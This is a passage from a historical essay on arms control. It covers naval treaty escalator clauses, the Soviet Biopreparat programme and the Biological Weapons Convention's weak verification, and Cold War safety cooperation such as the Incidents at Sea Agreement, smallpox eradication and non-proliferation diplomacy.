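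The clause lets a state respond to an outside power without ending the agreement, so R does not fall as far. But it also lets the rival grow, even if the outside power does not threaten that rival.

In July 1936, Britain used the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. Outside powers in Europe were building or planning more than 70 submarines at the time. The United States replied that it must "very reluctantly" keep the same amount. Britain's increase was 27 per cent of its limit, which entitled Japan to about 28,000 extra tons. Japan said it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, according to *Old Naval Vessels* in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

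Britain had increased only its destroyers, so its use of Article 21 gave Japan no right to extra submarines. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported that the British were not very alarmed. Washington suggested that Japan itself invoke the clause, and in December assured it that Japan was "the sole judge" of its own security needs, according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. The clause handled the dispute, but this was an easy test because the ships were old and the limits applied only until the treaty expired at the end of that month.

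### Battleships in 1938

The successor treaty of March 1936, between the United States, Britain and France, dropped the limits on total tonnage and capped the size of individual ships, with battleships limited to 35,000 tons. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, contains two ways to respond to outside powers. Under one, the limit on battleship guns would rise automatically from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose.

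The other remedy, Article 25, was stricter than the 1930 clause. It applied only if an outside power had authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to state exactly what it intended, and then consult the others for three months on how to keep its departure from the limits small. If they could not agree, each was free to exceed the limits.

In February 1938 Japan refused to disclose its building plans, complaining that it was party to "no fair disarmament treaty", according to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*. The United States wanted bigger battleships, but Secretary of State Hull (1938) privately told his embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan was building any. A few days later he proposed telling the other treaty parties that Japan's silence left them no alternative but to accept the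 reports that it was.

The United States at first wanted no new limit. At the consultation in April, according to the American ambassador Joseph Kennedy, the British argued that even a high limit was better than none, and the French feared that without one the European navies would start building larger ships. In May Hull offered a choice between a 45,000-ton limit and no limit. The three governments signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on 30 June, and Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain the same day. The British navy minister said that the limit was higher than his government had wanted and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938).

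The suspicions were correct. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937. The clause kept a common limit among the other powers until war broke out in September 1939, but it did not restrain Japan. Such a clause depends on knowing what outsiders are building, which would be even harder with AI, where some outsiders might be companies.

An escalator clause would have suited the nuclear treaties less well. The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered completely, so a proportionate increase would have left the limit at zero. The obstacle in the ABM Treaty was its ban on defending the whole country, and a higher limit on interceptors would not have lifted that ban. New START's ceiling could have been raised, but if the United States had added 400 warheads to match China's growth since 2020, Russia could have added 400 as well. The United States would then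 have faced 800 more warheads than before, 400 of them Chinese and 400 of them Russian warheads that the treaty had previously kept out of service.

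## Biopreparat and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave its parties no means of checking one another's compliance. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then expanded its own germ weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments were suspicious for years but did not press Moscow hard until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

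### A ban without inspections

In November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then worked out the final text with the United States, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

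The convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes. Whether a stock is legal therefore depends on what it is for. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the same equipment could produce enough for a bomb. The convention sets no numerical limit, like New START's 1,550 warheads, above which a state is plainly cheating.

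Inspections would have been difficult, and neither of the two main governments much wanted them. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. Washington had already given up its biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, so it lost nothing by signing even if nobody could check compliance. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty was a reasonable bargain for the United States only if Moscow also thought the weapons were of little use.

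### What Biopreparat hid

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since about 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered closing it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a top secret edict of 1971 instead prioritised the military uses of new biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected several Biopreparat institutes, dates its founding to 1973. Both dates can be right if the order took two years to carry out.

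Biopreparat looked like part of the Soviet drug industry, but it reported to a directorate of the defence ministry. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that grew microbes for medicines and food supplements, so new institutes with similar equipment did not stand out. The few people who knew what the institutes were for needed a special clearance, and the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons work.

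Biopreparat was only one part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Any such figure depends on how one counts workers at plants that also made ordinary vaccines and antibiotics.

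Zilinskas lists fifteen agents that the programme turned into weapons after 1972. Eleven cause disease in people, including anthrax, plague and Marburg virus disease, and the other four were for use against livestock. One of the eleven was smallpox, which the Soviet Union was helping other countries to eradicate.

Much of this account comes from scientists who defected or talked after 1991. The official papers are still secret, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. The scientists' testimony is stronger on what happened in their own laboratories, some of which foreign inspectors later saw, than on how the generals meant to use the weapons. Many thought that China was the target, and some expected the weapons to be used against the survivors of a nuclear war, but they were repeating or interpreting what military colleagues had told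 them.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military microbiology site in the city. The Soviet military did not reveal the cause even to local health authorities, who might have saved more lives had they known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

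Bad meat makes people ill wherever they buy and eat it, usually by infecting the gut, while airborne spores infect the lungs of people downwind. But no outsider could visit the city to check which had happened, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who looked into the case in the 1980s, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk. They mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, farm animals had died of anthrax along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown from the north, parallel to the zone, shortly before the outbreak. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the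 site.

Medical evidence supported the same conclusion. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that a March 1993 study found signs that the victims had breathed in the spores. Tainted meat could hardly have caused cases of inhaled anthrax along a line that followed the wind.

A map of deaths cannot show what the anthrax was for, since a vaccine laboratory could also have an accident, so the testimony of former weapons scientists matters. Zilinskas describes the site as a military plant for mass-producing germs for weapons, and says that the authorities closed the production unit and moved its work to Kazakhstan. In 1992 Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said that military work had caused it. It took about thirteen years to settle how several dozen people had died in a large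 city, and it required a new government willing to let foreigners in.

### Why cheat during détente?

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972, a month before Nixon's summit in Moscow opened a period of better relations. The Soviets had little to fear from American biological weapons, because the United States was destroying them in front of journalists.

Many people in the Soviet programme did not believe this. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at secret laboratories that the Americans were still working on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials said, as Russian officials still do, that the work had moved to universities and private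 companies.

The United States had helped to create this suspicion. In the late 1960s it ran a covert operation to convince Moscow, falsely, that it had a secret biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the operation "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced what Moscow already believed. They also conclude that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

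Fear of American cheating probably made the Soviet programme larger, but it does not explain very well why the Soviets started it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own reports that the American programme had closed. If the Soviet government feared hidden American weapons, it could also have asked for inspections in 1971, when it was negotiating the convention.

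One of the programme's strong supporters was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist with access to the party leadership, who wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that he had won over the leadership.

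His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ weapons programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. The claim that the Americans were cheating suited both men. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most decisions about weapons to the military, which habitually copied new American technology. So few officials knew about the programme that most of those working on détente probably could not have objected to it.

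The lack of inspections also made cheating less risky. Seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and the defection of 1989. If cheating goes undetected for that long, a government in the repeated game described earlier complies only if it values next year's payoffs at least about 96 percent as much as this year's. With such a long delay, almost any government that thought the weapons were useful would cheat.

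Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone, which makes it harder to explain the programme as a response to an American threat. The best explanation is that ambitious people persuaded a receptive military to adopt it, and that the United States had encouraged a false belief that helped them do so.

### The defector and the first visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British intelligence had collected a good deal of information by the mid-1980s, but Kelly writes that it took Pasechnik's account to get the attention of senior policymakers. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with it, and in 1990 he invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites.

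The two sides then negotiated over how long the visits would last, which sites they would cover and how many people could come. This gave the institutes time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. In January 1991, the team visited four institutes, all of which Pasechnik knew well.

At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials closed off the plague laboratories and some test chambers, claiming quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technicians admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, staff said their milling machines were for grinding salt and chambers built for explosive tests were for agricultural projects.

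The visits supported Pasechnik's account of the sites he had described. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. This corroboration is strong because Pasechnik had told the inspectors what to look for and Alibek then explained what the hosts had hidden. It does not cover the military sites, which the inspectors never saw. Kelly, who believed the case against Moscow, concedes that the visits produced no "smoking gun".

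### The trilateral process

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and ordered it to stop. That September the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, often called the Trilateral Agreement, which said that Russia had ended offensive research and dismantled its production lines. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three countries were to work out further visits and exchange information about their past programmes.

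That November Yeltsin's government held an inquiry into the Leningrad institute, with American and British observers. The observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators listened, and the inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. Visits to other sites followed:

| Date | Hosts | Sites | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Soviet Union | Four Biopreparat institutes | Blocked rooms and cover stories |
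| December 1991 | United States | Four former weapons sites or military contractors | Mostly remains of the programme that ended in 1969 |
| October 1993 | Russia | Pokrov and Berdsk | Signs of weapons work since 1975, such as fortified production buildings |
| January 1994 | Russia | Omutninsk, and Obolensk again | Similar signs at Omutninsk |
| February 1994 | United States | Two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease laboratory | A derelict weapons plant from the 1940s at one Pfizer site |
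| March 1994 | Britain | Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool | No banned activity |

Gorbachev first offered the visits without conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials wanted to visit the West in return. Reciprocal visits were familiar from nuclear treaties, where both sides have missiles to count. But here the Americans and British wanted to investigate a specific suspicion, and equal visits let the Soviets respond with suspicions of their own. After seeing the abandoned bunkers and filling lines in the United States in 1991, the Soviet team claimed that the Americans had kept a weapons capability in reserve.

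Equal numbers of visits also favoured Russia, which had many more suspicious sites than the United States or Britain. The governments planned visits in batches of four sites. Berdsk and Omutninsk each stood next to other organisations that worried the inspectors, but the Russians counted each legally separate organisation as a separate site, so inspecting a neighbouring organisation would have meant giving up a visit elsewhere.

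The return visits caused trouble in the United States as well. Pfizer worried so much about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to step in before it would admit the Russians. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. Evans Medical, which had help from British government advisers, handled its visit comfortably, so a lack of preparation may have been part of the problem.

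The decisive obstacle was access to Russia's military sites. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former programmes. The account Russia gave in October fell far short of what they expected, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. According to Zilinskas, the defence ministry had undermined Yeltsin's order by keeping its institutes running and closed to outsiders.

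The process lapsed without being formally ended. Russia's foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state in April 1996 and got no reply, and by then both governments had more pressing business. Kelly concluded that the demand for reciprocity had weakened the investigation, but that the visits might have stopped sooner without it. He credited the process with helping to bring about Yeltsin's admission and the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. But several institutes turned to civilian work because they needed the money, and many of their old directors kept their jobs.

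### The failed protocol

Meanwhile, the parties to the convention tried to add the inspections it lacked. In 1992 a group of experts began studying possible verification measures, and negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. In the summer of 2001 the United States rejected the draft and refused to negotiate further. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other governments knew Washington disliked the text, but few expected it to reject the negotiations too.

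The United States objected that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose companies and defence laboratories to spying. Kelly names the drug industry's reaction to the Russian visits as one cause of the American decision. The trilateral process lends some support to the first objection, since a small team with excellent intelligence could not find out whether Russia had stopped its biological weapons programme. Kelly doubted that any inspection procedure yet devised could settle that question.

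This was a demanding standard, however. Inspectors on the 1991 visits did not prove whether Moscow was complying, but they caught officials in contradictions and tested a defector's story. A protocol could have given other states the right to request such visits without waiting for a defector or a reforming president. It would probably have worked better against a new, small programme than against Russia's.

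The American position looked worse in September 2001, when the New York Times revealed three secret US defence projects, including a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet and a mock germ factory. The Pentagon said they were defensive and therefore legal. But the United States had left them out of the yearly declarations that parties make to build confidence, as Rissanen (2002) notes in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*. Some observers suspected that Washington had opposed inspections to hide such work. This was a milder form of the Soviet problem, since outsiders had to trust the American account of what the projects were for.

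Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the attacks did not change the US position. At the convention's review conference that November, US official John Bolton accused six countries of running secret programmes. He did not name Russia, though he said there were other such countries, which the United States would contact privately. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the US delegation demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

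China, Iran, Cuba and others were also obstacles. They had resisted moving to the chairman's compromise draft earlier in 2001, and became keen to resume the talks once Washington had blocked it.

### The dispute since 2001

The United States has continued to accuse Russia. In 2005 the State Department charged that Moscow "continues to maintain" an offensive programme, according to Arms Control Today (2005). A later report found that Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to meet their commitments on biological weapons (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). The department's April 2025 report again covers all three countries, as well as Iran (State Department, 2025). The department said nobody had verified the dismantling of China's offensive programme, which ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, according to The Washington Times (2025).

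Outside experts have been more careful about Russia. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" in 2012, because nobody outside knew what was happening in the three main military institutes. In a newspaper essay that February, Vladimir Putin had listed "genetic" weapons among future arms. Zilinskas considers the remark ominous, and such a weapon would almost certainly break the convention. But the remark is poor evidence of a programme, and the closed institutes could be doing either weapons work or legitimate defence work.

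After Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission. It now officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In April 2021 its foreign ministry dismissed that year's American compliance report as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made its own accusation, that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. The United States said the laboratories studied disease and protected public health. Russia used the convention's complaint procedure to ask the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The vote confirmed the weakness of the 1972 procedure, which lets any permanent member veto an investigation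 that the others want.

In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen it, including verification. The group works by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a result. The group's subject has also grown. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures should cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel as well as to people.

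In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a notable change for the United States, which had ended the protocol talks, but he did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it flagged a possible violation.

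AI might well help to find suspicious sites by comparing satellite images, equipment purchases and scientific publications, but it could not easily tell a vaccine project from a weapons project in the same building. In 1991 the inspectors already knew which institutes to visit and roughly what to look for, and their hosts still kept them out of the most important rooms. Better site selection would not have got them into those rooms, or into the military laboratories that Russia has never let them enter.

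## Safety and technical cooperation that lasted through the Cold War

While the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the ban on biological weapons, it kept to several other arrangements with the United States. The two navies followed common rules to avoid collisions, doctors from both countries helped eradicate smallpox, and diplomats worked together to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States also told the Soviets about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But the two governments cut much of their scientific cooperation after 1979, including joint work in space, so arrangements could break down even when their subject was peaceful.

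### Rules for warships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often flew low over each other's ships, bumped them and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew, while making a close pass at the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). A captain might also have mistaken a mock attack for a real one and fired.

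The United States proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs agreed on the text in two nine-day sessions and kept it "out of the political limelight", according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) quotes the agreement's main rules. A ship watching the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also warns mariners three to five days before doing anything dangerous at sea. The agreement set up a committee to study fixed minimum distances, but the navies never adopted any, so commanders still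 had to judge what distance was safe.

A 1973 protocol banned mock attacks on merchant ships and other non-military vessels. The following year, the US and Soviet navies adopted a shared code of signals so that a captain could announce a manoeuvre without knowing the other side's language.

Complaints go from navy to navy, through the naval attaché in each capital. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) explains the American procedure. A crew reports an incident promptly, then has 15 working days to send a full account with a chronology, charts and, ideally, video. Officers can raise the matter with the Russian attaché soon after it happens, and the instruction says such exchanges "are not diplomatic protests". The two navies then discuss the year's incidents at an annual review.

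This procedure let them deal with a reckless captain without turning his behaviour into a dispute between governments. The agreement also renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave six months' notice, so unlike New START, it did not need a new decision to stay in force.

### The annual reviews in bad years

Vice Admiral John Weinel led the American delegation to the first review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in May 1973. According to Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, he told his officers not to look for secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to accept that the Russians might be right. That October, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them and partly credits the agreement. However, the agreement had not ended all dangerous behaviour, as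 Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers towards the end of the crisis.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put the reviews of the Incidents at Sea Agreement at risk. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Pentagon officials had already thought of delaying the review due in Moscow on 12 May or moving it to a neutral city, and the head of the US Navy now considered postponing it. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against a delay because Moscow might claim that the United States had breached the agreement and demand a new one. He also argued that the review was where the Americans could complain about the *Harlan County*. His advice prevailed, and the delegation went (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary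 IncSea Celebrations*).

The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing the usual lavish entertainment outside Moscow. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Hospitality at the reviews stayed modest under President Ronald Reagan. The visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The professional meetings continued each year, so both governments could express disapproval without losing the meetings they needed.

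The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "Cut it out" and said that the Soviets stopped. American participants in the 1984 review found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory. These Americans had an interest in the agreement's reputation, but their account is specific and includes the Soviet violation as well as its end.

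Captain Edward Melanson, a member of several American delegations, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement politically because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The Soviet Union had traditionally been a land power, and Pedrozo says the agreement raised its navy's standing at home and abroad. The two navies wanted different things from the annual meetings, but both would have lost something if the meetings had ended.

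The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas. In early 1988, two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage that Moscow disputed, and Soviet ships rammed both. According to an Air University review of Winkler's book on the subject, the rules were unclear in such disputed zones. The negotiators had left out the quarrel over coastal waters, which made the agreement easier to sign but gave the navies no rule for this encounter.

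The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one on 25 May 2021, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea. Eleven more NATO members have made similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The US–China maritime talks of 1998 also borrowed many of the INCSEA provisions.

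### Telling the enemy about locks

A permissive action link blocks a nuclear weapon's arming system until someone enters the right code. The United States developed the first ones around 1960, after members of Congress found barely guarded American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

American officials wanted the Soviets to have such locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the devices in a public speech at a conference in Michigan. The disclosure carried little military risk for the United States, since a lock would not make a Soviet missile more accurate or more powerful. However, a government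 with safer weapons might feel able to spread them more widely or keep them at higher readiness.

The disclosure was a single act, so no later crisis could interrupt it. Soviet weapons eventually had comparable blocking devices, but it is hard to tell how much their designers learned from the Americans. Soviet leaders were so worried about disobedience that they might well have ordered the devices anyway.

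### Why the United States helped some states and not others

In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Ding (2024) asks why a country with good nuclear safety technology would withhold it when an accident anywhere could harm everyone. The usual explanations are that helping a rival is politically damaging and that the help might spread nuclear weapons. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters, and tests this on four cases using interviews and archives.

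| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Rivals can share a simple safety idea from a distance. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block a weapon's arming circuit, they could design one for their own weapons without showing those weapons to any American.

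Later locks were much harder to pass on. Designers put them deep inside the warhead, where a thief could not easily bypass them, and some locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Engineers fitting such a lock need to know how the rest of the warhead works. Much of the skill is also tacit, so people have to work alongside someone who has it and cannot learn it all from documents. An American adviser would have to explain enough to be useful without revealing American designs, and the hosts would have to describe their own weapons without revealing weaknesses. Ding finds that scientists could do this only after close technical cooperation had built trust between them.

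American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on nuclear security after 1991, which gave their scientists time to get to know one another well.

Contact with China was more limited. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the Chinese as latecomers to nuclear science and security who were eager to learn from the Americans when relations opened in the 1970s. The two countries' weapons laboratories began cooperating only in the mid-1990s, mainly on protecting and tracking nuclear material. This cooperation ended after a few years, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The laboratories therefore never reached the point where they could safely discuss advanced locks on nuclear weapons.

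Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave it training and equipment to guard nuclear sites, but not the advanced locks. The two countries distrusted each other, and Pakistani officers feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

Hostility alone cannot explain this pattern. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviets around the time of the Berlin and Cuban crises, but withheld advanced methods from China in the 1990s, when it was on much better terms with China than it had been with the Soviets. Fear of spreading nuclear weapons better explains the US decision on Pakistan than the one on China, which had had the bomb since 1964.

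But Ding's explanation depends on politics more than it may seem to. Scientists can build trust only if their governments let them meet, and politicians in Washington cut off contact with the Chinese laboratories. With only four cases, it is also hard to separate the effect of trust between scientists from other differences in 1990s Russia, when Moscow was short of money and Washington feared that Russian weapons might be stolen. The study provides good evidence that complex safety help needs long contact, but weaker evidence on whether such contact would have been enough in China's case if the spying allegations had still come when they did.

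### Smallpox

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, at a meeting of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Minneapolis. It had already eliminated the disease at home, but travellers kept bringing it back. The campaign had too little money until 1967, when the WHO started a larger programme under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. Smallpox was then killing about two million people a year.

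The Soviet Union supplied the campaign to eradicate smallpox with more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which kept its strength in hot countries. The United States provided much of the money and many of the specialists, and an American company gave up its royalties on a forked needle that used less vaccine per person. Field teams also switched from trying to vaccinate everybody to finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case, which needed far fewer doses.

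The WHO ran the smallpox eradication programme, so neither superpower had to work under the other, and most of the staff came from the countries where the disease was spreading. The work continued through the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Middle East war of 1973. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The fieldwork was over by then, so the campaign did not have to continue through the worst US–Soviet tensions of the 1980s.

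The campaign also did not restrain Soviet work on smallpox as a weapon. Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, said that a Soviet medical team had collected the strain in India. Moscow benefited from the eradication of smallpox while preparing to use the virus in war, and people who were no longer vaccinated would have been more vulnerable to an attack.

### Keeping the bomb from other states

American and Soviet diplomats wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Neither government wanted more nuclear powers, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. In August 1967 the two countries presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Both signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. The Soviet Union led the invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later, and the US Senate delayed its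 approval until March 1969, but the treaty took effect in 1970.

Some of the earlier contacts were informal. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes Nikita Khrushchev and the American envoy Averell Harriman watching athletes from their two countries compete while discussing peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasts to dig canals. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the American and Soviet governments joined other suppliers in drawing up common rules for nuclear exports. *Once and Future Partners* (Potter and Bidgood, 2018) examines seven little-known cases of such cooperation.

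In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to try to prevent a South African nuclear test. That summer the Soviet Union discovered, probably through a spy, that South Africa was building a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and a Soviet satellite photographed it. On 6 August Leonid Brezhnev sent President Jimmy Carter a message asking for help in stopping a test. American intelligence confirmed that the site existed, and the United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressured the South African government. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to carry out a test.

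Moscow had found the site but had no influence in South Africa, while Washington and its allies traded with the country and could threaten to cut off nuclear supplies. Moscow also used the affair as propaganda, publicly accusing the West of helping South Africa get the bomb. Carter still acted on the warning because US satellites could check it.

The pressure stopped the test but not the weapons programme. South Africa went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990. American policy towards the country was already hardening, and the Wilson Center notes that the Kalahari affair "only added fuel to the fire". A 1978 law let the president ban nuclear fuel exports to states that did not open every nuclear facility to international inspection.

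Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, call the circumstances of 1977 exceptional, but cooperation of this kind was not unusual. From December 1982, American and Soviet officials usually met twice a year to discuss non-proliferation. They kept meeting in 1983 and 1984, after the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

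### The exchanges that governments cut

Other cooperation was much less durable. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter put off most cultural and economic exchanges with the Soviet Union. In January 1980 Moscow banished the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky, and the US National Academy of Sciences responded by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet academy. Scientists stopped this exchange themselves, so experts will not always keep a dialogue going when politicians fall out.

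Reagan went further after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. He announced that the United States would not renew its agreements with the Soviet Union on energy and on science and technology.

Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement on space in May 1972, a day before their navies' agreement. Engineers from both countries then designed a common docking mechanism, partly so that either country could rescue the other's crews. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz joined in orbit for about two days. The two countries renewed the agreement in 1977 and discussed docking the American space shuttle with a Soviet station, but Reagan let it lapse in May 1982 in response to martial law in Poland. Some work continued, including American experiments on Soviet satellites carrying animals, but the two governments did not sign a new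 agreement until April 1987.

One joint space project continued after the general space agreement lapsed in May 1982. In 1979 the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France had agreed to build a satellite system to pick up distress signals from ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982, and that September the satellite helped rescuers find three people from a plane crash in British Columbia. The United States and the Soviet Union lost mostly prestige and scientific knowledge when a docking mission was cancelled, but cancelling the satellite project would have put American and Canadian pilots at risk.

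### Did the cooperation that lasted matter?

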